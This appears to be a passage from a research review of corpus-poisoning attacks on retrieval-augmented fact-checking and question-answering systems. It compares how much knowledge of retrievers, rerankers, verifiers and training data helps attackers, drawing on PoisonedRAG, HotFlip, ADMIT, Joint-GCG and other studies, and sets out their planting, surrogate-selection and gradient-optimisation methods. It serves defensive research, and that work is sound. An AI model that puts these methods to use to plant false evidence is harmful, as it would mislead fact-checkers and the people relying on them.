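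The paraphrase attack depends more on the retriever, because it generates several paraphrases and keeps the one the retriever ranks lowest. However, it has no ESIM result. Another version of the character attack uses the retriever's scores to choose which characters to change. It cut accuracy on supported claims to as little as 25.9%, but the comparison of retrievers does not include it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether text optimised against one retriever works against another.

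Some of Abdelnabi and Fritz's planting attacks used no retriever, though they did not repeat their planting attacks with surrogate retrievers. In one, a language model wrote supporting sentences from the claim alone, and KGAT retrieved 70.1% of them. When a surrogate verifier picked the most convincing sentences, the figure rose to 85.7%. Another planting attack rewrote existing evidence and used KGAT's own retriever throughout, and KGAT retrieved 99.1% of those sentences. The extra retrieval did not lead to more wrong verdicts, as accuracy on refuted claims was 42.0% without the retriever and 43.7% with it. The two attacks differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison.

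### PoisonedRAG with and without the retriever

PoisonedRAG offers a cleaner comparison, though it tests question answering rather than fact-checking. Each planted text has one part that states the false answer and another that gets the text retrieved. An attacker without access to the retriever uses the question itself as the second part, while one with white-box access modifies the question with HotFlip. The rest of the attack is the same, so any difference in the results comes from access to the retriever's parameters.

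Zou and colleagues reported these results in 2024 for a system that used the Contriever retriever and Google's PaLM 2 language model. HotpotQA's questions require information from more than one passage, and MS MARCO's corpus consists of web documents.

| Dataset | Texts in corpus | Attack success, black-box | Attack success, white-box | Retrieval F1, black-box | Retrieval F1, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
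| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 94% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.94 |

White-box access improved retrieval slightly where there was room for improvement, but it did not produce more wrong answers. Each dataset had 100 target questions, so one percentage point is one question. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip slightly damages the meaning of the text, and that an intact question may help the text mislead the language model as well as get retrieved. White-box access did raise the attack success rate in some other configurations, for instance from 83% to 93% on MS MARCO with a version of Contriever fine-tuned on that dataset.

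Knowing the question helps an attacker far more than having the retriever's gradients. When Zou and colleagues planted only the part with the false answer, the retrieval F1 on Natural Questions was 0.48. Adding the question to the planted text raised it to 0.96, and optimising the question with HotFlip, which uses the gradients, raised it to 1.00. On MS MARCO the same steps gave 0.36, 0.89 and 0.94. On HotpotQA the false answer alone reached 0.99, so neither step could raise it much.

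A later test with a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, produced lower success rates but a similarly small gap between the black-box and white-box attacks. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports success rates of 62% for the black-box attack and 64% for the white-box attack on Natural Questions, 81% and 79% on HotpotQA, and 81% and 78% on MS MARCO.

### Transfer between dense retrievers

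These results may suggest that the attacker's choice of retriever hardly matters. For text made entirely by optimisation, it matters a great deal.

In their 2025 reproduction of HotFlip, Li and colleagues optimised strings against each of seven dense retrievers, then tested every set on all seven. They used training questions from Natural Questions to build the strings and different questions to test them. Their "attack success rate" is the share of test questions for which at least one string reached the top 20 results, so it measures retrieval, not wrong answers. With 50 strings in a corpus of 2.7 million passages, the white-box success rate for Contriever, using strings optimised against Contriever itself, was about 99%. When strings optimised against one retriever were tested on another, most success rates were 0.0%. Li and colleagues think this is because each retriever represents tokens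 differently, so a token replacement that raises the score in one does not raise it in another.

The same pattern holds for newer retrievers built on large language models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran the test on eight retrievers and three datasets, again with 50 strings. White-box success ranged from 0% for GTE, on every dataset, to 99.5% for Contriever on HotpotQA. Other retrievers fell in between, such as Qwen3 at 11.0% and Linq at 43.8% on HotpotQA. But every transfer from one retriever to another succeeded less than 1% of the time, even when the target was Contriever.

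HotFlip failed against GTE, but that does not show that every attack would fail. The researchers could not explain GTE's resistance, partly because its developers have not published the details of its training.

The near-zero transfer rates only cover an attacker who takes strings built for one public model and uses them unchanged on another. A more determined attacker would first train a surrogate to imitate the target, then optimise strings against the surrogate. Li and colleagues (2026) did not try this because it would have been expensive and because a weak surrogate "can substantially underestimate attackability". Strings built on a poor imitation may fail even when the target is vulnerable. They describe surrogate-based attacks as an open threat.

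PoisonedRAG and HotFlip give such different results because they get text retrieved for different reasons. A HotFlip string exploits peculiarities in how one model turns tokens into vectors, and another model is unlikely to share them. Fluent text about the claim scores highly because it resembles the passages that every retriever is supposed to find, so a defender can't remove that weakness by switching to another competent retriever. Abdelnabi and Fritz's surrogates work for much the same reason, since any competent retriever can find the sentences worth editing.

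White-box access helps an attacker most when they don't know the claim. In the 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues also built strings from passages in the corpus, without using any questions. They added strings equal to 0.01% of each of two small collections, or about one string among 8,674 documents and six among 57,638. With Contriever, at least one string reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries on both collections. The attack had little effect on Dragon+ or the two versions of DPR. Such strings contain no false statement about a claim, so even where the attack worked, the most they could do to a fact-checker is crowd out genuine evidence.

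### Keyword search, hybrid search and rerankers

Many systems don't rely on a dense retriever alone. Some use hybrid search, which combines a vector-based ranking with a keyword ranking. The most common keyword method, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. BM25 has no learned parameters, so HotFlip has no gradient to follow.

Neither gives much protection against text that shares the query's words. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents per query, each containing the query and some unrelated text. One of their two collections, SciFact, consists of scientific claims and research abstracts. They tested four retrievers: BM25, latent semantic analysis (an older vector method), a hybrid of the two, and a small dense retriever.

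On SciFact, at least one planted document reached the top ten for every claim with all four retrieval methods. On the other collection, the share of medical queries for which this happened ranged from 82.4% with latent semantic analysis to 98.8% with the dense retriever. The hybrid's share was 91.0%, slightly lower than that of either method it combines. The attacker in this test doesn't need to know which method the system uses.

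Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, and genuine evidence often still appeared alongside the planted documents. With hybrid search on SciFact, 54.7% of claims still had at least one relevant document in the top ten, down from 66.3% before the attack. For those claims, a verifier would have had genuine evidence to weigh against the planted text.

A reranker makes more difference. This is a second model that compares each of the retriever's candidates with the query in more detail and reorders them. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, to a question-answering system based on the language model Llama 3 8B. They trained the rerankers only on clean data. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions.

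| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer plus the question (black-box PoisonedRAG) | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| False answer plus optimised text (white-box PoisonedRAG) | 44.2% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| False answer only | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

Here, white-box access to the retriever made the attack less effective, with or without a reranker. Text that simply stated the false answer lost the least effectiveness under reranking, and with ELECTRA it was almost as effective as text that included the question. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reranker can detect when part of a passage doesn't fit with the rest, which a retriever comparing two vectors may miss. Some of the drop may have occurred simply because they added the question to every candidate, clean or planted, before reranking, which removed the advantage of having copied it.

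A reranker is another model the attacker may know. Yang and colleagues developed an attack for someone who has the reranker's parameters but doesn't know the retriever, the language model or the corpus. They consider this realistic because rerankers are often small and publicly available. The attack starts with fluent text and changes the characters that most improve its rank, about 1% of the text, so the passage remains readable.

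## How much does it help to know the verifier?

A verifier may still reject a planted passage after the retriever returns it. Wu and colleagues compared their attack, ADMIT, with PoisonedRAG on fact-checking claims. The system retrieved at least 99% of the passages from both attacks, but ADMIT produced the wrong verdict an average of 13.8 percentage points more often. ADMIT's attacker tests each passage on a surrogate verifier before planting it. Other attackers use no verifier or a much simpler one, and a few have the real model's parameters.

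### Attacks that use only the claim

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, the attacker knows the claim but nothing about the verifier. Du, Bosselut and Manning generated ten false articles per claim by giving the claim as a title to Grover, a language model trained on news. They tested three fact-checkers on FEVER claims whose correct verdict was Refuted or Not Enough Information. In a weaker version of the attack, only one planted sentence could enter the evidence set. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

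| Fact-checker | Correct verdict | No attack | One planted sentence | All articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | Refuted | 72.50 | 48.63 | 42.45 |
| KGAT | Not Enough Information | 69.01 | 19.52 | 15.59 |
| CorefBERT | Refuted | 74.03 | 47.22 | 39.63 |
| CorefBERT | Not Enough Information | 72.07 | 22.38 | 17.54 |
| MLA | Refuted | 78.71 | 73.04 | 71.84 |
| MLA | Not Enough Information | 73.13 | 48.81 | 31.87 |

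Planted sentences also push genuine ones out of the evidence set, which could lower accuracy by itself. To check this, Du and colleagues replaced the planted sentences with random ones from Wikipedia. KGAT's accuracy on Refuted claims then fell by only 6.63 points, compared with 30.05 before, so most of the damage came from the content of the planted sentences.

The results probably overstate the attack's effect somewhat. For about 20% of claims, Grover copied the claim word for word, and the fact-checkers got these claims wrong more often than the rest. Du and colleagues judged that the copying did not change their conclusions. They also assumed that an attacker could give each article a title that the document search would match.

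MLA resisted the attack much better than KGAT on Refuted claims. To find out why, Du and colleagues paired each system's retriever with the other's verifier and ran the attack again.

| Retriever | Verifier | Accuracy, Refuted | Accuracy, Not Enough Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | MLA | 71.84 | 31.87 |
| MLA | KGAT | 49.89 | 18.18 |
| KGAT | MLA | 23.42 | 30.24 |
| KGAT | KGAT | 42.45 | 15.59 |

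On Refuted claims, MLA's verifier was the more robust of the two when it used its own retriever, but the less robust when it used KGAT's. Du and colleagues suspect that training tunes a verifier to the kind of evidence its own retriever returns, so it does worse on other evidence. An attacker with a copy of the verifier but not the retriever could therefore badly misjudge how robust the whole system is.

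### Choosing sentences with a simple surrogate

In planting attacks, Abdelnabi and Fritz used their surrogate verifier, which reads one sentence at a time, mainly for *stance filtering*. A text generator writes many candidate sentences for a false claim, and the attacker keeps the one that the surrogate scores as the strongest support:

s\* = argmax_s P_A(Supported | *c*, *s*)

Here *c* is the claim, *s* is a candidate sentence, and P_A is the probability from the attacker's surrogate. Abdelnabi and Fritz sampled 60 candidates when rewriting existing evidence and 160 when generating new sentences. They also built a version of the rewriting attack that uses the retriever both to select which words to replace and to choose among the candidates. KGAT's accuracy on Refuted claims was 71.2% before any attack.

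| Attack | How the attacker chose among candidates | Accuracy on Refuted claims | Planted sentences retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with a surrogate verifier | No selection | 51.2% | 95.2% |
| Rewriting with a surrogate verifier | Stance filtering | 38.4% | 94.4% |
| Rewriting with the retriever only | No selection | 53.8% | 86.4% |
| Rewriting with the retriever only | Highest retrieval score | 43.7% | 99.1% |
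| Generation | No selection | 61.2% | 70.1% |
| Generation | Stance filtering | 42.0% | 85.7% |

For rewriting, stance filtering lowered accuracy by a further 12.8 points, even though KGAT retrieved slightly fewer of the planted sentences. The extra drop must therefore come from sentences that misled the verifier more effectively once retrieved. For generation, filtering lowered accuracy by a further 19.2 points, but KGAT also retrieved more of the filtered sentences, so the higher retrieval rate explains part of the drop. Filtering had an even larger effect on claims with too little evidence, lowering accuracy from 60.5% to 32.2%.

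Retrieval score was a fairly good substitute for stance in choosing rewritten sentences. It left the fact-checker's accuracy only 5.3 points higher, because a rewritten sentence that closely matches a claim usually agrees with it too.

The difference was bigger for camouflaging. With the same limit on altered characters, the lookalike-character attack cut accuracy on Supported claims to 39.6% when a surrogate verifier guided it and to 62.3% when the retriever did. Abdelnabi and Fritz think the verifier is better at finding the words that matter, while a retriever may give weight to words like "is" just because the claim also contains them. An attacker without a surrogate verifier could make up for this by altering more characters.

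### Practising on a language model

ADMIT's attacker tests drafts of the false passage on GPT-4o, which serves as the surrogate verifier. GPT-4o judges the claim from the draft and from stand-ins for the evidence that the passage will have to outweigh. The attacker finds these stand-ins by web search, or has a language model write them if the search finds too little. If GPT-4o does not return the verdict the attacker wants, a language model revises the draft and GPT-4o judges the claim again, for up to 50 attempts.

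Wu and colleagues tested the finished passages on 100 claims from each of four datasets: FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER and HealthVer, which covers health claims. They used 11 language models as verifiers and measured retrieval separately with four retrievers. With five planted passages per claim, the average attack success rate was 86% when the system retrieved five passages and 75% when it retrieved ten.

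The first of these figures partly reflects the small evidence set, since five planted passages can fill a set of five and leave no genuine evidence to contradict them. The success rate rose by 15.5 points when the attacker added the fifth passage, compared with 3.1 points for the fourth. With ten passages retrieved, at least half the evidence was always genuine, so 75% is the better measure of how often false text can mislead a verifier that also sees genuine evidence.

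Two tests in which Wu and colleagues removed parts of the attack indicate how much the surrogate contributes. When they removed the stand-in evidence and the surrogate verifier, success on FEVER against o1-mini fell by about 32 points, while retrieval hardly changed. Most of the attacks that stopped working produced Not Enough Information. Knowing the opposing evidence and having a verifier to practise on may each have helped, but their separate effects are unknown because both parts were removed together. In the second test, they kept both parts but allowed only one draft, and success against GPT-4o fell by between 8 and 17 points, depending on the dataset.

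The surrogate did not have to match the target. In a separate run on FEVER, Wu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with smaller open models as both the surrogate verifier and the passage writer. The table shows attack success rates with ten passages retrieved.

| Verifier under attack | Attacker used Qwen2.5-14B | Attacker used Qwen2.5-32B | Attacker used GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 81% | 81% |
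| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 63% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 62% | 61% |

Against a GPT-4o verifier, an attacker who practised on GPT-4o did no better than one who practised on Qwen2.5-32B. With 100 claims per cell, differences of a few points mean little, but a large advantage from practising on the same model would have shown up. An attacker who practised on the weakest surrogate did 3 to 11 points worse than one who practised on GPT-4o.

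The way Wu and colleagues chose their claims makes transfer look somewhat easier than it is. They kept only claims that GPT-4o judged correctly from clean evidence, then used the same claims for the other ten verifiers without checking that those models also judged them correctly. A claim that another model already got wrong in the attacker's favor therefore counted as a successful attack.

The verifier's prior knowledge also made a large difference. On separate sets of FEVER claims, ADMIT succeeded against GPT-4o on 52% of the claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly both with and without evidence, and on 98% of those for which GPT-4o had answered Not Enough Information both times.

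### A newer model in four designs

All 11 verifiers date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have replaced them. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested a somewhat newer model, GPT-5-mini, on question answering. The attacker knows the right answer to each question and plants one document per question. The attacker doesn't know which system will read the document and doesn't consult any verifier while writing it.

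Korn ran GPT-5-mini in four designs. The simplest reads ten passages and answers. The second, an agent, can search again before answering. The third, a debate system, gives each passage to a separate copy of the model. The fourth, a recursive system, writes code to sort through about 2,600 passages. Korn compared a plain false statement with CorruptRAG, an attack whose wording also discredits the sources that give the right answer. The table covers only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and for which it received the planted document.

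| Design | Plain false statement | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% |

A newer model did not guarantee safety. One document among ten misled the simplest design on four out of five questions, but it misled the recursive system on fewer than one in four. An attacker would learn little from knowing that a defender uses GPT-5-mini without also knowing how the system uses it.

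Korn could not establish why the recursive system did best. Its method of comparing passages may help, or the number of genuine passages may dilute the false one. The results for the debate system are less reliable because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack.

### Full access to the model

With white-box access to a language model, an attacker can compute which changes to a document would make a wrong answer more probable. Joint-GCG, by Wang and colleagues, does this for the retriever and the language model at once, on question answering. It starts with a false document like PoisonedRAG's and adds a string of 32 tokens. It then replaces tokens in the string step by step, much as HotFlip does, but follows a combined gradient:

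G = (1 − α) G_V + α G_R

G_V is the gradient for the language model, G_R is the gradient for the retriever, and α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. The two models split text into different tokens, so the attack first converts the retriever's gradient into the language model's vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues planted one document per question and retrieved five passages. They tested two retrievers and two language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on 100 questions from each of three datasets. Adding the optimised string raised the false document's success rate from between 27% and 60% of questions, depending on the combination, to between 87% and 99%. In PoisonedRAG, white-box access to the retriever alone had produced no comparable improvement. Most of the gain came from the language model's gradient. With the Contriever retriever, leaving out the retriever's gradient lowered the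 success rate by at most 2.3 points.

The gain depended heavily on the exact model. The next table gives success rates on MS MARCO, the set of web questions, with BGE as the retriever.

| String built for | Tested on Llama 3 | Tested on Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| No string | 31% | 27% |
| Llama 3 | 87% | 41% |
| Qwen2 | 41% | 92% |

Compared with the unoptimised document, the string built for Llama 3 added 56 points on Llama 3 but only 14 on Qwen2. The string built for Qwen2 added 65 points on Qwen2 and 10 on Llama 3. Each string added about two points on GPT-4o. These results suggest that most of what the attacker learned from one model's parameters was useless against another, though Wang and colleagues describe the transfer as notable, and even a small gain would presumably help an attacker.

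Transfer between retrievers looked stronger. When documents were optimised for one retriever, the other returned them for 80% to 100% of questions. But the documents already contained the question, and even without optimisation Contriever returned 98% of them and BGE 70%.

Joint-GCG's attacker also sees the genuine passages that will appear beside the planted one. When Wang and colleagues replaced these with invented passages during optimisation, success with Contriever and Llama 3 on MS MARCO fell from 94% to 62%, compared with 51% for a document with no optimised string. The system still retrieved every planted document. Even with all of both models' parameters, the attacker lost about three quarters of the string's benefit by not knowing the other passages. A known defence, randomly altering 5% of the characters in the language model's input, cut success to 53%. An optimised string seems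 to work only with a particular model and particular surrounding text.

### Why false evidence transfers

ADMIT's passages differ from Joint-GCG's strings in the same way that fluent text differed from HotFlip strings for retrievers. Every verifier must return Supported when the evidence supports the claim, and a passage that plainly states a false fact relies on this. Abdelnabi and Fritz's transfer tests, on three verifiers other than KGAT with BERT, show the contrast within one study. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

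| Attack | Claims | CorefBERT | KGAT with RoBERTa | CorefRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuted | 72.8 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Rewriting | Refuted | 36.9 | 44.9 | 42.1 |
| Generation | Refuted | 39.7 | 43.2 | 45.2 |
| None | Supported | 87.5 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Lookalike characters | Supported | 39.9 | 60.6 | 65.1 |

The character attack became much less effective only on the two verifiers based on RoBERTa, which splits text into tokens differently from BERT. Allowing the attack to alter more characters restored some of its effectiveness.

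Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that KGAT readily accepts any sentence that agrees with the claim. This may come from its training on FEVER, which gave it no practice with conflicting evidence. In an extreme test that fits this suspicion, Du and colleagues appended the claim itself to relevant Wikipedia articles, which added no information. KGAT's accuracy fell to 23.78% on Refuted claims and to 0.02% on claims with too little evidence.

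FEVER's training data cannot be the only source of such weaknesses. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) tested persuasive rewording against two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on FEVER and one not, giving both the correct evidence. Accuracy on FEVER fell from 90.3% to 76.1% for the FEVER-trained version and from 89.3% to 77.1% for the other. Because both are versions of the same model, the experiment does not show whether unrelated models have the same weakness.

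*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* tested only a trained classifier. It suggests that a language-model verifier could be harder to mislead because it can compare passages, or easier to mislead because it may follow instructions hidden in one.

### Turning Supported into Refuted

In the early studies, true claims were harder to attack than false ones, as we would expect if verifiers favour agreement. An attacker can support a false claim by restating it, but to refute a true claim, the attacker needs a counterclaim and then evidence for it.

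Du and colleagues tested counterclaims written by a program, and KGAT's accuracy on Supported claims rose from 86.2% to 87.5%. They then wrote counterclaims by hand for 100 claims, and accuracy rose from 92% to 93%.

Part of the problem was the generated text. For the claim that Bessie Smith was a singer, the program proposed that she was a vegetarian, which doesn't contradict the claim. Grover then wrote an article that placed her in a choir, which supported the original claim. The language models of the time also often ignored a "not" and wrote evidence for the true version.

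Abdelnabi and Fritz had a little more success with hand-written counterclaims for 150 claims. Adding the counterclaims to the genuine evidence lowered KGAT's accuracy only slightly. Removing the genuine evidence cut accuracy from 91.3% to 42.0%, and then adding the counterclaims raised it to 52.6%, so some of them must have helped the claims they were supposed to refute. Others worked as intended, because the share of changed verdicts that became Not Enough Information fell from 86.4% to 38.4%, and the rest became Refuted. But KGAT often kept its verdict of Supported even when the counterclaims clearly contradicted the claim, as with Soul Food.

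ADMIT's results suggest that this protection is much weaker in language-model verifiers. Half of its target claims were Supported and half Refuted, and the attacker always wanted the opposite verdict. Wu and colleagues do not report success rates for each half, but the totals give a minimum for the Supported claims. On SciFact, with ten passages retrieved, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o for 82 of 100 claims, so even if all 50 Refuted claims flipped, at least 32 of the 50 Supported ones must have become Refuted. On FEVER, 63 attacks succeeded, so the minimum is only 13 of 50.

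GPT-4o may give more weight to contradicting evidence than KGAT does, which would make it a better fact-checker on clean evidence but an easier target for false refutations. The attacker's text has also improved, because GPT-4o can write a coherent passage against a true claim, which Grover and the GPT-2 model used by Abdelnabi and Fritz often could not. Running ADMIT's passages on KGAT would help distinguish between these explanations.

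## What can an attacker do with only a sample from the same distribution?

Abdelnabi and Fritz's attacks on KGAT depend on models that the attacker trains. The attacker trains a surrogate verifier on claims paired with evidence sentences and verdicts, and text generators on Supported claims paired with the sentences that support them. In most of the experiments, the attacker used the same FEVER training claims as the defender. If the defender kept those claims private, the attacker would have to find or write others.

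### Four data positions

An attacker's labelled claims can relate to the defender's in four ways. In the table's examples, the defender trained the verifier on FEVER.

| The attacker's data | Example | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's training set | All of FEVER's training claims | Nothing |
| A random subset of that set | One in ten of those claims | Most of the defender's examples |
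| An independent sample from the same source | New claims that other people write from Wikipedia under FEVER's rules | All of the defender's examples |
| Data from another source | Claims from political speeches or scientific papers | All of the defender's examples, and any assurance that the claims are similar |

A random subset of the defender's training data gives the attacker more than an independent sample from the same distribution, because it contains some of the examples the verifier was trained on. If FEVER's annotators mislabelled a claim, a surrogate trained on that claim may learn the same mistake as the verifier. A surrogate trained on an independent sample would share that mistake only if the mislabelling came from a habit that the annotators of both samples had.

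Abdelnabi and Fritz's case for assuming a same-distribution sample rests on Wikipedia being public. The attacker can work from the same text as the defender's annotators, and would be short only of labelled claims. (FEVER is public too, so an attacker could simply download it. The assumption matters for a defender who labels a similar dataset in private.)

This argument is stronger for the evidence than for the claims. FEVER's annotators started from popular pages and altered many of their claims in set ways, such as negating them. An attacker who wrote claims differently would have the right evidence but a different mix of claims, and the balance of verdicts might also differ. FEVER's training set has about 80,000 Supported claims, 29,000 Refuted ones and 35,000 with too little evidence, so an attacker who wrote equal numbers of each would not match the defender's distribution. Abdelnabi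 and Fritz suggest that their taxonomy could extend to private datasets and different distributions, but they did not test either case.

### Training on a tenth of FEVER

They tested how much the amount of data matters by training the attacker's models on random subsets of FEVER's training claims and attacking KGAT again. With 10% of the data, the attacks' effect fell by at most about 3.5 percentage points.

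One attack improved, the planting attack in which a language model, GPT-2, writes new sentences supporting a false or unverifiable claim. With 10% of the data, it cut KGAT's accuracy to 25.1% by planting only two sentences per claim, compared with 28.9% for the earlier attack by Du, Bosselut and Manning, which generated whole articles.

Both figures appear to be averages over Refuted claims and claims with too little evidence, because the article attack's separate results of 42.4% and 15.5% average to about 28.9%. By the same calculation, GPT-2 trained on all the data left KGAT's accuracy at 37.1%. With only a tenth of the data, this attack was therefore about 12 points stronger.

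Abdelnabi and Fritz attribute this to the kind of sentence each model writes. GPT-2 produces more varied sentences that better match the genuine evidence in its training set when it has more training data, and simpler sentences that support the claim more directly when it has less. For the claim "Tilda Swinton is a vegan", one generated sentence mentioned her work "as a vegan and as a journalist" and the recognition it earned her. Grover, the model behind the article attack, only repeated the claim.

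That explanation fits KGAT's apparent tendency to accept any sentence that agrees with a claim, although Abdelnabi and Fritz did not test it by varying directness alone. If it is right, the extra data taught the generator to imitate Wikipedia, which made its sentences less effective at misleading KGAT. The improvement would then be weak evidence of the value of knowing the defender's data. A human reader might also find the simpler sentences less convincing, though Abdelnabi and Fritz found that these sentences still balanced success and plausibility better than Grover's.

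A more basic limit is that the experiment varied only the size of the attacker's dataset. Every subset came from the defender's training claims, so the experiment did not test an attacker who had an independent sample or data from a different distribution. The attacked claims came from FEVER's separate development set, so the attacker had not trained on them, but the same annotation process had produced them.

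Ten percent of FEVER is roughly 14,000 labelled claims, about 8,000 of them Supported. The whole of AVeriTeC has a third as many claims. Writing and labelling 14,000 claims by hand would be a large project for an attacker.

A better test of the same-distribution assumption would be to split FEVER into two parts with no claims in common, then train KGAT on one and the attacker's models on the other. Splitting it by Wikipedia article would be stricter, because it would keep together the different versions of a claim that annotators often wrote from one sentence.

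### Why an imperfect surrogate can be enough

The attacker doesn't need a surrogate that matches the defender's verifier on everything. Let S be the event that an attack works on the surrogate, and T the event that it works on the target. Then

P(T) ≥ P(S) − P(S and not T)

The success rate on the target is at least the success rate on the surrogate minus the share of all attacks that work on the surrogate but fail on the target. Subtracting these failures leaves the attacks that work on both, and the target's success rate also includes any attacks that work on the target alone.

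Suppose an attacker prepares planted evidence for 100 claims, with these results:

| | Works on the target | Fails on the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the surrogate | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Fails on the surrogate | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The bound is 80% − 15% = 65%, and the actual success rate is 70%. Only the 15 attacks in the top row that fail on the target lower the bound. The surrogate could be a poor fact-checker and disagree with the target about hundreds of other claims without affecting this result. For a complete fact-checker, an attack also fails on the target if the retriever misses the planted passage.

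The failure rate has to be measured on manipulated evidence. If the two verifiers disagree on 3 claims in 100 when the evidence is clean, it doesn't follow that the attack must succeed at least 77% of the time, because they may disagree at a different rate when the evidence has been manipulated.

In Abdelnabi and Fritz's transfer tests, the accuracy of CorefBERT and the RoBERTa version of KGAT on Supported claims differed by 4 points with clean evidence, but by almost 21 points after the attack with lookalike characters.

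Two verifiers trained on the same distribution should tend to agree on ordinary claims and evidence, but an attacker's text isn't ordinary, and the attacker has selected it using the surrogate. An attacker who generates 160 sentences and keeps the one that the surrogate scores highest will tend to keep sentences that the surrogate overrates. The surrogate's scores may therefore mispredict the target verifier's response more often for the chosen sentences than for the other 159.

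An attacker without access to the target cannot measure how often the attack fails, but can estimate this using a sample from the same distribution. The attacker can split the sample in two, train a surrogate on each half, and see how often evidence prepared on one fails on the other. The estimate is useful only if the defender's verifier differs from the surrogates about as much as they differ from each other.

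### Independent samples

Researchers have tested attacks that use independent samples against image and malware classifiers. The idea is old in computer security. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks that corrupt training data, credits Nelson, Biggio and their colleagues with first proposing that an attacker could draw a surrogate dataset from the defender's distribution.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of how well this works, using models that tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and the attacker could not query the target. When they trained the surrogates on only 20% of their data, or 1,180 images, attacks built on simpler surrogates transferred about as well as they had with the full data. The main findings also held for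 an Android malware detector.

Demontis and colleagues concluded that an attacker could succeed with almost no knowledge of the model, given a small amount of similar data. They traced this partly to how stable the surrogate is. If ℓ is the surrogate's loss on an altered input, a number that rises as the model gets the input more wrong, its variability is

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

where E is the average over surrogates trained on different samples from the same distribution. When V is low, another sample would have led the attacker to much the same attack. When V is high, the attack depends on accidents of one sample, and the defender's model, trained on a different one, probably doesn't share them. Simpler models learn smoother functions and have lower V, so they usually made better surrogates.

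Their analysis also gives the fraction of a white-box attack's effect that an attacker can achieve with a surrogate, for small changes to an input. This fraction equals the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's gradients, so if the cosine is 0.6, the attack increases the target's loss by 60% as much as a white-box attack would. The formula doesn't apply exactly to planted evidence, because an attacker can't change a sentence by a tiny amount the way they can change a pixel.

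*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also found that the surrogate's smoothness and its similarity to the target largely determine whether image attacks transfer. Both findings suggest that the simple, single-sentence surrogates in *Fact-Saboteurs* may have helped the attacks, though Abdelnabi and Fritz did not compare them with more complex ones.

The digit test always used separate samples, so it could not show what the attacker would have gained from having the defender's actual examples. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied the attacker's access to those examples in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. They objected that earlier studies gave the attacker the model's exact training data but no knowledge of the model itself. They argued that, in practice, companies often describe their models publicly but rarely share their labelled data.

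They trained the surrogate and the target, which had the same architecture, on equal numbers of images and varied the share of images the two had in common from 0% to 100%. Dataset size therefore stayed constant while the overlap changed, a control that the FEVER experiment lacked.

The results depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which each have 100 types of object, attacks tended to be more successful when the attacker had more of the defender's images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. The correlation was 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing. On CIFAR-10, which has ten types of object, it was −0.43, meaning attackers tended to do better with fewer of the defender's images. Richards and colleagues could not explain this reversal.

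Part of the difficulty is that they also varied how many types of object the two models had in common. When they changed the attack so that it no longer relied on any particular type, sharing more data helped the attack more consistently. These later results are probably the closer parallel, because a fact-checker's three verdicts are easier to guess than a private list of object types. They give some reason to think that testing an attacker with a random subset of FEVER overstates how well the attacker would do with an independent sample of the same size. We can't estimate the size of that effect for KGAT from these results, because they show only a correlation and come from tests on photographs.

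### Data from another source

In practice, the attacker's data may contain different kinds of examples from the defender's. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of commercial image-recognition services, notes that a surrogate dataset should approximate the target's distribution, but that attackers usually have far less data than the services do. Attackers can enlarge a small dataset by adding altered copies of its images, which helps a surrogate learn more from those images but cannot add kinds of examples that the dataset lacks.

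In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) built datasets that differed only in their source. For each of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, and cleaned both in the same way. They then trained 72 models and tested whether attacks transferred between them.

Attacks worked better when the two models had the same architecture, whether or not their images came from the same search engine. For telling cats from dogs, attacks from models trained on Bing images against models trained on Google images did about as well as attacks in the other direction. For telling men from women, attacks on the Google-trained models did better, perhaps because those models were less accurate to begin with. Both directions involve a mismatch, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the mismatch itself weakens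 an attack.

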